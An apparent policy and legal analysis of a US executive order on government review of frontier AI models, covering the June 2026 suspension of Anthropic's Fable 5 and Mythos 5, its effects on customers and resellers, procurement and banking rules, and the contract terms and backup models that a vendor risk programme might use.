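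Delays would get worse if the number of reviews outgrew the staff. If analysts' projections are right, about 57 more models a year will pass 10^26 operations between 2027 and 2030. If each had a 90-day review, about 14 reviews would be under way at any time. S. 5616 would have authorised $50 million for its office and let officials choose which models to review, so they could have focused on the most worrying ones. Raising the threshold as the technology advances would also help. The FRONTIER Act allows officials to raise its compute threshold but never to lower it, which would be a problem if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing.

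Compulsory access would also create more targets for spies, especially if several governments demanded copies of the same weights. A law can reduce this risk by having officials test a model on the developer's servers instead of taking a copy. The EU's rule is fairly flexible here because it starts with API access, although it allows for more. A less visible drawback of compulsion is that a developer who resents the duty may give testers only the help the law requires.

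Fixed compliance costs would hurt small developers most. A $5 million compliance programme would take 10% of the revenue of a company earning $50 million, but only 0.1% of the revenue of one earning $5 billion. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned that large companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against competitors. S. 5616 had no revenue test, and it defined developers to include anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, so a small company adapting someone else's model could have had to meet federal security standards.

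The FRONTIER Act handles this better. Its sponsors argue in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that tying coverage to large AI investments spares smaller innovators. This is mostly right, although any developer above the compute threshold would still have to publish reports and disclose incidents. The spending test also leaves a gap, because the yearly audit applies only to developers that meet the revenue test as well. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion in three years and earned $40 million would avoid the audit, however dangerous its model.

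The current arrangement also has barriers for small companies, since many have not seen the framework and don't know how to take part. With a public rule, they would at least know what was required of them. If the government paid for the testing, giving access could cost a small developer less than hiring an auditor. The duty to give access could then apply to any developer with a sufficiently capable model, and audits could be required only of companies that can afford them.

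## How does the arrangement reach a developer's customers?

Executive Order 14409 places no duties on companies that buy a covered frontier model or build products on one. The order's text in the Federal Register has nothing like the flow-down clauses often found in government contracts, which make a contractor pass requirements on to its suppliers. A software company that builds on a covered model doesn't have to tell the NSA or check whether the developer took part in the framework.

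The order and the government's other powers over developers can still affect customers. Some of these effects have already happened, and others are predictions, mostly by law firms.

| Route | Effect on a customer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A new model arrives late, or goes to selected partners first | Documented for GPT-5.6, before the framework existed |
| Continuity | A model the customer uses stops working | Documented in June 2026, under export law |
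| Eligibility | The customer has to keep some of its staff away from a model | The rule is documented, but enforcement by customers is a prediction |
| Contract | Resellers pass on the developer's conditions | Documented, for conditions the developer chose itself |
| Procurement | Companies selling AI to the government accept extra terms | Documented, but not linked to access before release |
| Supervision | Banks have to manage the risk of relying on an AI supplier | Existing rules, unconnected with the order |

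Section 4 of the order, on prosecuting computer crime, comes closest to affecting customers directly. Ropes & Gray (2026) suggests that companies check whether their AI agents, programs that act on other systems with little supervision, could exceed their permitted access. Section 4 may make prosecution more likely, but it doesn't make anything newly illegal.

### Later releases

A month of government access followed by two weeks for trusted partners would delay other customers' access by the full six weeks only if the developer could otherwise have released the model immediately. If the developer needed that month for its own preparations anyway, the delay would be only two weeks.

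Such a delay usually has little effect on competition because most companies wait together, according to Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a briefing from the law firm Fenwick. They expect the delay to matter mainly when a competitor gets early access as a trusted partner, or when a business needs something specific in the delayed model. If the new model fixes a known flaw in the old one, for example, customers may have to live with the flaw for another month, and a small company may have to take engineers off other work to build a workaround. The developer might be able to patch the old model separately, but the order doesn't explain when an updated model needs a new review, so a cautious developer might hold back the patch too.

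The clearest example of a delay is OpenAI's 13-day limited preview of GPT-5.6. No developer appears to have publicly attributed a delay to the framework itself.

### The suspension in June 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which offers Anthropic's models on its Bedrock platform, posted a notice about the suspension on 12 June, about four hours after the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic. Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the notice on an outage-tracking site. AWS may have cut off access before it posted the notice.

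GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 the same day throughout Copilot, its coding assistant. At GitLab, another platform for software developers, users who selected Fable got an error message, and the failed requests caused high error rates in GitLab's services, according to the incident record, GitLab's *Duo* (2026). Engineers removed the model from the product, which reduced the errors, but users had to choose another model by hand.

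Pingoru (2026) recorded that AWS had closed its incident by 16 June, although both models were still unavailable. A customer that only watched for open incidents would have stopped seeing the problem about two weeks before Fable came back. Published support dates didn't help either. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page lists 9 June 2027, a year after launch, as the model's earliest end-of-life date. Such a date limits when a supplier may retire a product in the ordinary course of business, but it can't stop the government from restricting it.

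Security teams were among the unhappiest customers. On 14 June more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the administration to lift the restriction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They argued that it had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They were well placed to judge the effect on defenders, but their claim about risk is harder to credit, since they wrote two days after the letter and officials had published almost nothing about the risk. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that companies with early access had been using Mythos to look for flaws and test their defences, and that the suspension shortened the time they had before attackers could use similar tools.

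The disruption was probably modest for most customers. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. GitLab rated its incident at the third of its four severity levels. Legion LegalTech was an exception because it had already built its platform on Fable. The same letter sent a year after launch would have affected many more companies in that position.

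Fable returned on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services. The company promised to restore it on the big cloud platforms as quickly as possible, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on Bedrock the same day. But Anthropic explained that when Fable's new, stricter classifier blocked a request, the service now sent that request to the older Opus 4.8. A company that had tested its software on Fable in early June therefore had some reason to test it again in July.

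### Keeping some users out

The June directive applied to foreign nationals, but no customer had to enforce it because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. If a developer could instead keep a model running for permitted users, its customers might have to do much of the work of identifying those users.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains why this would be difficult. Checking who logs in to the developer's website isn't enough, because many people use a model without knowing it. An employee abroad may use a sales program or coding tool that sends requests to the model in the background. Some software also switches to the newest model automatically. The law firm therefore advises companies to trace every direct and indirect connection to a restricted model and find out which foreign employees, contractors and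 affiliates can reach it.

The research firm Forrester predicts in *Total Recall* that developers may need to collect citizenship details from subscribers and from their business customers' employees. It compares this to the "know your customer" checks that an earlier executive order sought from cloud companies. The law firm Steptoe expects that global firms might have to decide which staff may use which tools by citizenship rather than role. Under the June directive, a company that admitted only American citizens would exclude people the government allowed to use the model, because the export rules treat lawful permanent residents like citizens.

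Gloster warned that a broad restriction could also split security teams and lead people to use unapproved tools. This seems likely when engineers in several countries work on the same code. If only half of them are allowed to use the model, the others may ask a colleague to run their requests, which would defeat the purpose of the restriction.

### Conditions that come with the model

Developers can also set conditions on a model that apply to customers of every company that resells it. In the best-documented case, Anthropic keeps Fable users' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days so that its safety systems can detect misuse that isn't visible in a single exchange. This period is unrelated to the government's 30-day access window. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic calls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "Covered Models" under this policy, but that is the company's own label and doesn't mean the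 NSA designated them.

Resellers put the condition into their own terms. GitHub left Fable off by default for business customers and told those customers' administrators that turning it on "constitutes acknowledgement of this requirement", so one administrator could accept the condition for every programmer in the company. AWS required customers to change a setting to allow data sharing. It warned them that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary" and that Anthropic required human review. Customers that had chosen AWS to keep their data there had to give up that protection to use the model.

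Microsoft stopped offering Fable to its own staff through its internal version of Copilot because the retention policy conflicted with Microsoft's rule against retaining data, but it still offered the model to customers, according to InfoQ. By September, Anthropic had loosened the requirement slightly. Its next model, Fable 5.1, still required retention by default, but some eligible enterprise customers could use it without retention (GitHub, 2026). Smaller customers presumably had less room to negotiate.

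Anthropic chose this condition itself, so it isn't an example of the order affecting customers. But if the government and a developer agreed to limit who could use a covered model, the developer could apply those limits to every customer through the same kind of setting or contract term.

### Selling AI to the federal government

Companies that sell AI to federal agencies do have flow-down duties under separate purchasing rules. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys much of the government's commercial technology, issued a contract clause for large language models on 28 September 2026. The clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, a change to an agency's purchasing rules that can apply before formal rulemaking.

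The clause became much narrower as GSA revised it. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it would also have banned AI components made or controlled by non-US entities. GSA dropped the ban in June, but the new draft's requirements flowed down through the whole supply chain, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Those requirements would have reached developers with no direct contract with the government.

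The final clause applies only if a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. A contractor that uses a chatbot for its own paperwork is generally outside the clause.

Contractors have to pass "applicable requirements" on to companies that handle government data as part of the system, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) adds that these subcontractors must be doing AI work such as design, development, deployment or monitoring. The requirements on data include:

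- keeping it on agreed premises or on services authorised under FedRAMP, unless the contracting officer consents in writing
- separating it from other customers' data
- not using it to train or improve models unless the contract allows this
- deleting it when the contract ends, unless told otherwise
- reporting security incidents within 72 hours of discovery

Whether a model's developer counts as a subcontractor that handles government data depends on how the contractor runs the model. If the model runs on a cloud platform and the developer never sees the prompts, the clause may not flow down to the developer. Fable would be different, because under its data policy the prompts go to Anthropic. A contractor offering Fable to an agency might then need written consent for where the data goes and Anthropic's agreement to the clause.

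The contractor remains responsible even for a model it does not control. For instance, it must disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request, which it may know only if the developer tells it. A small company that resells a leading model will have trouble getting the developer to agree to special reporting terms. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

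Other federal purchasing rules cover data handling and the behaviour of AI products. The White House budget office (OMB) issued two memoranda on buying AI in 2025, both before the order. In April, it told agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Its December memorandum dealt with political bias in language models. Both were instructions to agencies, so they reach vendors through contract terms. The Defense Department's long-standing cybersecurity clause requires contractors to pass its terms on to subcontractors that handle certain sensitive defence information, whether or not AI is involved.

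### Will review become a purchasing requirement?

In June, several law firms predicted that the voluntary framework would become less voluntary over time. Hayes and colleagues wrote that voluntary terms tend to end up in procurement standards, sector guidance and contracts. Ropes & Gray expected broad participation to turn the framework into a de facto standard of care, which courts or customers might use to judge a company that stayed out. Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the framework could become a basis for more federal oversight. TechTarget particularly doubted whether review would stay voluntary for companies that work with federal agencies.

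GSA finished its clause almost four months after the order, so it could have included a requirement that the government see a model before release. None of the published accounts of the clause by MeriTalk, Mondaq, Legal 500 and FedScoop describes one. The clause does give the government rights as a customer. It can run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and other factors, and suspend its use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

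The prediction has precedents. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance for critical infrastructure, and Trump made it compulsory for federal agencies three years later. In a smaller example, noted by Legal 500, GSA's clause identifies the AI work it covers by referring to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Ropes & Gray's example, California's certification scheme for AI vendors, is less helpful because it was a purchasing rule from the start. It may show how such a rule spreads to the rest of the market, but not how a voluntary programme becomes one.

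It matters that both NIST documents were public, because a contracting officer can't sensibly demand compliance with a framework that most bidders haven't read, or proof of a result on a classified test that the developer may never have received. A simpler option would be for an agency to buy only models whose developers have testing agreements with CAISI, which five large developers are already known to have. That would be easy to check, but it would shut out smaller developers and wouldn't show that CAISI had tested the particular model.

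The prediction therefore hasn't come true in GSA's clause, though six months is a short time. GSA still plans formal rulemaking with public comment and could add such a requirement then.

### Banks and their suppliers

Banks already have to manage the risk of depending on an outside supplier, whether or not the model they use is covered. A bank may depend on a developer it has no contract with. For example, two technology services companies, Tata Consultancy Services and DXC, have agreements with Anthropic to bring Claude into products and systems for banks and other regulated firms.

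In June 2023, the US Federal Reserve and two other federal bank regulators issued joint guidance on suppliers. They expect a bank to investigate a supplier before signing, negotiate suitable terms, monitor its performance and plan for the end of the relationship. They also expect banks to take more care with suppliers that support critical activities, and to consider a supplier's subcontractors. The guidance isn't legally binding, but bank examiners can raise the same subjects in inspections.

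New York's cybersecurity regulation, known as Part 500, applies to banks, insurers and other firms licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. These firms need written policies for suppliers that can access their systems or hold their non-public information. Their continuity plans must also identify the outside companies they can't operate without. The last of the regulation's 2023 amendments took effect in November 2025.

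The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Firms must keep a register of their contracts for technology services and include certain terms in those contracts. If a service supports a critical or important function, the firm also needs a plan for leaving the supplier. A model that a bank uses continuously over the internet would probably count as a technology service.

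These rules would have made a bank more likely to know by 12 June that it relied on Fable, but they might not have helped it much that evening. A plan for leaving a supplier usually assumes weeks or months to move to another one, while Anthropic had about 90 minutes to switch the models off. A bank would have needed a second model already connected and tested. Having two software vendors wouldn't have been enough if both used Fable.

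Regulators could also bring pre-release review into banking without a new law. If American examiners began asking banks whether their AI suppliers had taken part in the framework, banks would soon ask their suppliers. There is no public sign that examiners have started asking, and a bank would currently struggle to verify a supplier's answer.

### From the developer to a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses software that drafts discharge summaries. The software's maker sends each request to Fable 5 through AWS, and its contract requires it to give the hospital written notice of any major interruption within three business days. The first two rows below come from the events of June, and the rest are invented.

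| Time (Eastern) | Who learns of the restriction | How |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic | A letter from the Commerce Department |
| By 9:26 pm | AWS | A request from Anthropic, which AWS then announces |
| Later that night | The software's maker | Failed requests, or the AWS notice |
| Saturday morning | Nurses and doctors | An error message where the draft should be |
| Wednesday 17 June | The hospital's contract manager | The vendor's written notice |

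The hospital's managers are the last to find out, five days after Anthropic, even though every company has kept its promises. Ward staff notice the problem earlier but don't know the cause, and may spend the weekend calling the hospital's own technicians. Anthropic's public statement on Friday would help only someone who knew that the discharge software used Fable.

If the software switched automatically to Opus 4.8, the ward would keep getting drafts and might not notice the change. This would be much better for patients waiting to go home, as long as the older model wrote accurate summaries. But the hospital might have tested the software only with Fable, and it wouldn't know to check unless it was told about the switch. Individual prompts can also be switched on an ordinary day. When AWS launched Fable, it said that prompts judged harmful in areas including biology and health would go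 to Opus 4.8, so that model might write the summary for an unusual case.

Under American health privacy law, a software vendor that handles patient records for a hospital needs a written agreement with the hospital and similar agreements with any subcontractors that receive the records. If the software vendor turns on AWS's data-sharing setting, patients' notes may also go to Anthropic for 30 days, so Anthropic needs to be part of that chain of agreements. The hospital might not know that its vendor had changed the setting.

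The hospital would probably learn even less about a review before release. The developer and the NSA would know that a model was covered, and any trusted partners might work it out, but the government publishes no list of covered models. The hospital's software supplier could be one of those partners without the hospital knowing. Most of the 150 organisations that joined Anthropic's Mythos programme in June were vendors with many clients in fields such as healthcare, power and water, according to a report from the trade publication Becker's, reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Anthropic wouldn't name the partners for security reasons, but they were free to identify themselves.

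HFMA's *Why hospitals and health systems are trimming vendors from their AI roster* (2026) reports that some hospitals are using fewer AI vendors, partly because Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, now offers its own AI. A hospital with fewer vendors has fewer companies to ask which models they use, but an interruption at any one of them could affect more of its wards.

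## What should a customer's vendor risk programme ask and agree?

A vendor risk programme is a company's procedure for vetting, agreeing terms with and monitoring its suppliers. The hospital in the last example needed one that covered the model inside its software as well as its direct suppliers. No programme can stop a government from restricting a model, but a good one helps a customer find out quickly what has stopped working and replace it.

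The steps in a vendor risk programme are to list the uses of frontier models, rank them, question the suppliers, agree terms, monitor the results and prepare to leave. The federal bank regulators' 2023 guidance on suppliers follows roughly the same order. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, recommends contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party AI. Both documents predate the category of covered frontier models. More specific advice comes mostly from law firms and analysts, many of whom wrote in June 2026, before anyone knew how the Fable suspension would end.

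### Listing and ranking the uses

A company can list its direct use of a model fairly easily. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page explains how a customer can export a spreadsheet of its usage, broken down by model and API key.

Models inside bought software are harder to find. Forrester recommends asking suppliers for a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components) that includes details of its AI models. The list may not show where a request goes if the first model fails, so Greenberg Traurig also advises customers to check aliases (names that can point to different versions), routing and fallback behaviour.

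Employees also build their own tools. Make, which sells software for automating office tasks, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that automations using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. This was a routine retirement, unrelated to the Fable suspension three days earlier. A company that listed only its contracts with AI developers would have missed it.

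In finance, the supplier's suppliers are called fourth parties. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog, reports that a non-binding AI risk framework for financial services calls for vendors to disclose which AI providers they use. The blog also claims that bank examiners are moving towards expecting the same. A bank would do well to check this claim with its own examiner.

The customer should then rank each use twice, once by the harm an interruption would do and once by the harm a changed model would do. People may not notice a changed model as they would an interruption. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk* gives the example of an AI agent that reviews a complaint, chooses a response and issues a credit. If the developer retunes the model, the service stays up but the agent may start making different decisions.

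At a bank, a tool that summarises internal meetings would rank low for both interruption and change. A chatbot that explains fees might rank low for interruption, because customers can phone instead, but high for change, because it could mislead thousands of people before anyone complained. Fraud review would rank high for both. The bank can just record the meeting tool and apply the rest of the procedure only to the other two.

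### What a supplier can and can't answer

The obvious question is whether a model is covered, but suppliers are least likely to answer that one. Ropes & Gray point out that even a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, because the threshold and the government's assessments appear to be classified. A developer that has asked the government may have agreed to keep the answer confidential. A software company that builds on the model would know only if the developer told it.

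A developer that refuses to say whether a model is covered isn't confirming that it is. If developers said "no" about every uncovered model and declined to comment only on covered ones, declining would reveal which models are covered. A careful developer will therefore decline in every case. The customer should record "can't say" separately from "no", and shouldn't reject a supplier for answering "can't say".

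Suppliers may be equally unable to say what government testers found, how close a model came to the threshold or whether officials are considering a restriction. They can usually answer questions about the practical consequences:

| Question | What to look for in the answer |
|---|---|
| Which model and version does the product use, and on whose servers? | A named version, and any model that takes over when the first one refuses or fails |
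| Are there limits on who may use it? | Rules on nationality, location or type of work, and who has to enforce them |
| Did the developer release it in stages? | The dates, and whether this supplier had early access |
| How much notice do you give before withdrawing a model? | A number of days, and the people who receive the notice |
| Which earlier model would stay available? | A named model, its earliest retirement date and the supplier's test results |
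| Could government testers reach our data? | Where the supplier and developer keep prompts and answers, for how long, and who can open them |
| What happened to your service between 12 June and 1 July 2026? | When it failed, what replaced the model and when customers heard |

The last question is useful because the supplier answers it with a record instead of a promise. A supplier that didn't use Fable can describe its most recent serious outage.

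The question about data should cover both testers' access and legal demands. Section 3(b) of the order is about access to models, and testing a model before release shouldn't give officials customers' prompts. But a developer that stores prompts can still receive an ordinary legal demand for them. OpenAI's *Business terms* let the company disclose a customer's confidential information when the law requires it, provided it makes reasonable efforts to warn the customer first. A supplier can therefore truthfully say that testers have no access to customer data, even though the government might obtain some of that data through a legal demand.

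If a supplier did say that its model was covered, that would mean only that the model was good enough at hacking to pass a secret test. The designation would not certify that the model is safe, since the order sets no pass mark for safety and the developer can decline any further examination. It would not be a defect either, because the same skill can find flaws in the customer's own software. A model may be uncovered simply because nobody submitted it. The designation also does not measure how well a model does the customer's own task, such as recognising fraud for a bank.

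Knowing whether a model is covered might help a customer judge the risk of interruption, since the two models that the Commerce Department restricted in June were unusually good at hacking. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* suggests working out which developers are likely candidates for designation. A customer can do this roughly from the cyber test results that developers publish, without asking anyone to reveal a secret.

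### Terms to seek, and the likely objections

Standard contracts give customers little protection. *Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026) surveyed 20 of them, as they apply to customers in Britain and the rest of Europe. The law firm Bristows draws on the survey in *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026) and explains that many contracts let the provider suspend a service where the law requires it. The contracts often treat a government order as force majeure, an event outside a party's control that excuses it from performing. The provider can then stop supplying the service, while the customer usually still has to pay.

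Anthropic's commercial terms were similar shortly before the suspension. According to ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right*, which quotes the terms as of May 2026, Anthropic could suspend access if the law prohibited the service and would not be liable for the customer's losses. In a June 2025 copy of its services agreement, OpenAI at least promised an email if an update materially reduced what the service could do.

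A customer with some bargaining power could ask for the five terms below. The wording is a starting point for a lawyer, and the periods are examples.

| Subject | Term in plain words | Supplier's likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | If a government restriction will stop or limit our use, you will tell us within 12 hours of learning of it, or as soon as the law allows | The law may forbid us to tell you, and we may find out when you do |
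| Earlier version | If you change or withdraw a model, we may keep using the previous one for 60 days, as long as supplying it is lawful | The developer decides when to retire a model, and old models take up computing power |
| Leaving and refunds | If the model is unavailable for 10 days, we may leave without penalty, and you will return fees for any service we did not receive | A government order is outside our control |
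| Delay | If a government review delays a new model, we pay nothing for it until it arrives, and our deadlines move by the same number of days | We don't control the review either |
| Pass-through | You are responsible for the AI suppliers you choose, and will forward their notices within one business day | We buy on the developer's standard terms and can't change them |

The supplier's concern about notice has some merit. Forrester warns that a vendor may be legally barred from giving notice, which is why the draft has an exception. But no such secrecy applied in June, when Anthropic announced the suspension the same day. In the hospital example, a shorter deadline and an inbox that someone reads at weekends would have prevented most of the delay.

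Some customers may want the contract to require the vendor to disclose whether a model is covered. National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) recommends a similar duty for AI systems that the law classes as "high-risk". The vendor would have to report a change in classification, and the customer could leave if the system became high-risk. That works when both sides can read the legal definition. With a covered frontier model, the duty might force the vendor to break either the contract or a confidentiality agreement. It seems better to require notice of the consequences of covered status, such as a new limit on who may use the model.

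The 60 days for an earlier version match the minimum notice Anthropic gives before retiring a publicly released model, so a supplier that buys directly from Anthropic should be able to agree. A reseller may give less notice. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, normally emails customers 14 days before it retires a model, though it may adjust this to fit the schedules of developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Customers should ask the company they pay. The term helps only if the older model is outside the restriction, as Opus 4.8 was in June.

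Refunds are easier to obtain than compensation for lost business, because the supplier returns only money it hasn't earned. Bristows argues that a contract should allocate the risk of regulatory change explicitly instead of treating it as force majeure. The firm also suggests a lower fee when the service falls back to a less capable model, which would suit a customer that can keep working but is getting a worse service than it paid for.

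TechTarget recommends covering delay in the contract, since neither side fully controls the timetable once a review begins. Hayes and colleagues advise companies to leave room for delay in contracts with their own customers too, and not to promise them a model that hasn't been released. Without those precautions, a software company would still have to absorb the delay, even if its contract with its supplier were strict.

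The objection to pass-through will probably cause the most argument. Mondaq compares it with the early years of cloud computing, when software suppliers argued that a failure at a big cloud provider was like a power cut and not their responsibility. Buyers replied that the supplier, rather than the buyer, had chosen the cloud provider and had a contract with it. The two sides eventually agreed to share responsibility. Mondaq expects agreement to be harder for AI because the model affects what the product does as well as whether it runs.

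A workable compromise is for the supplier to promise what it controls. It can't guarantee how someone else's model will behave, but it can forward notices, test a substitute in advance and help the customer switch. Mondaq's *AI In Commercial Contracts* notes that suppliers want freedom to update models and will question which changes are "material" enough to report. The parties could agree on a fixed set of test cases and treat a change as material if the results get worse by more than a set amount.

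Little is known about how well any of these terms would work. There is no well-known court decision on what a supplier owes its customers when the government restricts a model, and the lawsuit by Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech won't provide one, because Legion sued the government. Stoel Rives' *Securing and Contracting Agentic AI* warns that today's best contract provisions could be obsolete within 12 to 24 months. Bristows says that, in its experience, AI providers negotiate only when a deal is large or strategic enough.

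### Monitoring after signature

Strong contract language gives "a false sense of security" unless the customer devotes resources to enforcing it, according to Today's General Counsel's *Be Careful When Contracting Agentic AI to Mitigate Serious Risks*. For a model, enforcement mostly means watching for withdrawals and changes in quality.

Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its Claude API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Amazon Bedrock and one of Google's services set their own schedules, so the same model can have different retirement dates on different platforms. A customer needs to assign someone to check them. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, giving 60 days' notice. That period includes the year-end holidays, when many companies avoid changing important software.

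To notice changes in quality, a bank could keep a few hundred past fraud cases with known outcomes and run them through the tool every week. It should use the same cases each time so that staff can see which decisions changed, because the total score might stay the same even if the tool had begun to miss one kind of fraud and catch more of another.

National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) recommends a procedure for updating the contract after a major model change or a new regulatory requirement. The terms on incident notices are one candidate for an update. The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued on 16 October calls on organisations to notify anyone whose systems an AI agent has compromised and to share timelines with them. It is voluntary and mainly addresses companies that train or evaluate agents, but the National Law Review suggests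 checking that vendor contracts are consistent with it.

### Is a substitute worth the money?

Suppose a bank's fraud-review tool is worth $40,000 a day, and the bank loses the model behind it for 19 days, as long as the public went without Fable. With no substitute, the bank loses $760,000. If it has a tested substitute running after five days, it loses $200,000, which is $560,000 less.

Whether that is worth the money depends on how often such interruptions happen. If keeping the substitute ready costs $60,000 a year, including a second contract and regular testing, the arrangement pays for itself when the yearly chance of a 19-day interruption is above about 11% ($60,000 ÷ $560,000), or roughly one interruption every nine years. At $150,000 a year, the chance would have to be about 27%, or roughly one every four years.

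Nobody can estimate the chance of an interruption with much confidence from a single episode. The calculation assumes that the substitute is as good as the original. If it provides only 80% of the value, the bank loses another $8,000 on each of the remaining 14 days. The total loss rises to $312,000, the saving falls to $448,000 and the break-even chance at $60,000 a year rises to about 13%. A substitute that takes five days to start doesn't help in a four-day interruption.

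But the bank would have to do some of this work anyway. The five Opus and Sonnet models whose retirement Anthropic announced in 2026 each lasted 12 to 15 months from the date in the model's name. A bank that uses such models has to test a replacement about once a year. If half of the $60,000 pays for tests it would run anyway, the extra cost is $30,000 and the break-even chance is about 5%.

A refund would help the bank much less. If the tool costs $2,000 a day, a refund for 19 days would be $38,000, or 5% of the loss without a substitute. If a bank has to choose, it should put its effort into the substitute rather than the refund clause.

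### Preparing to leave

The easiest substitute is usually an older model from the same developer, because the software needs few changes. An older model would have been enough in June, but it would not help if the government restricted all of the developer's models or the developer's whole service failed. The most important uses therefore justify a second developer. Steptoe advises against letting anything critical depend on a single model.

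Forrester thinks it would be a mistake for American customers to flee to a foreign model, because a European or Chinese model is subject to its own government and export rules. But it does suggest looking at foreign providers as a backup, and at running models locally. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has a copy that no developer can switch off, although the model may be less capable and the bank has to maintain it.

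Approval can take longer than the technical work. Greenberg Traurig advises a company to check its internal policies, its promises to customers, any limits on where data may go and the rules of its industry before it switches models. A bank could complete most of these checks in advance. If that cut the start time from five days to one, the bank would save a further $160,000 in each long interruption. During the switch, the bank should also record when access stopped and which model it used instead, since an examiner or a customer may ask later.

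A substitute that works now may fail within months. For example, the October 2026 version of Anthropic's API returns an error if a program sends the "temperature" setting, which controls how varied a model's answers are. Software written for an older model may send that setting routinely. A short trial every few months, in which staff move some work to the substitute, would catch this kind of problem.

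Leaving a supplier for good takes more preparation. The customer needs its instructions to the model, its test cases and its data in a form another supplier can use, and a promise that the old supplier will delete its copies. Mondaq suggests that the contract also provide for help in moving the work.

### A small buyer

A ten-person accounting firm can't negotiate with a leading developer and shouldn't spend much time trying, but it can choose between suppliers' standard terms. *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question* (Walter, 2026), a lawyer's advice for start-ups and growing companies, offers some useful points to compare, including how much notice the provider gives of a material change, whether the old version stays available for a while, whether the firm can export its data and whether it can leave. Walter's most important question is what the firm's fallback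 would be, which the firm has to answer itself.

The firm can pay monthly, even at a slightly higher price, as a rough substitute for termination and refund rights, because it then never has much money at stake. It can also send the table of questions above to the maker of its accounting software, which is more likely to reply than the model's developer. Finally, it can avoid promising its own clients anything that depends on one model.

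A firm's preparation should be in proportion to its expected loss. If an interruption costs the firm $300 a day, one lasting 19 days would cost $5,700. If the chance of that happening is one in ten each year, the expected loss is $570 a year, which would pay for perhaps an afternoon of someone's time. An afternoon is enough to list the tools that use AI, open an account with a second provider, try a few typical tasks on it and make sure somebody remembers how to do the work by hand.
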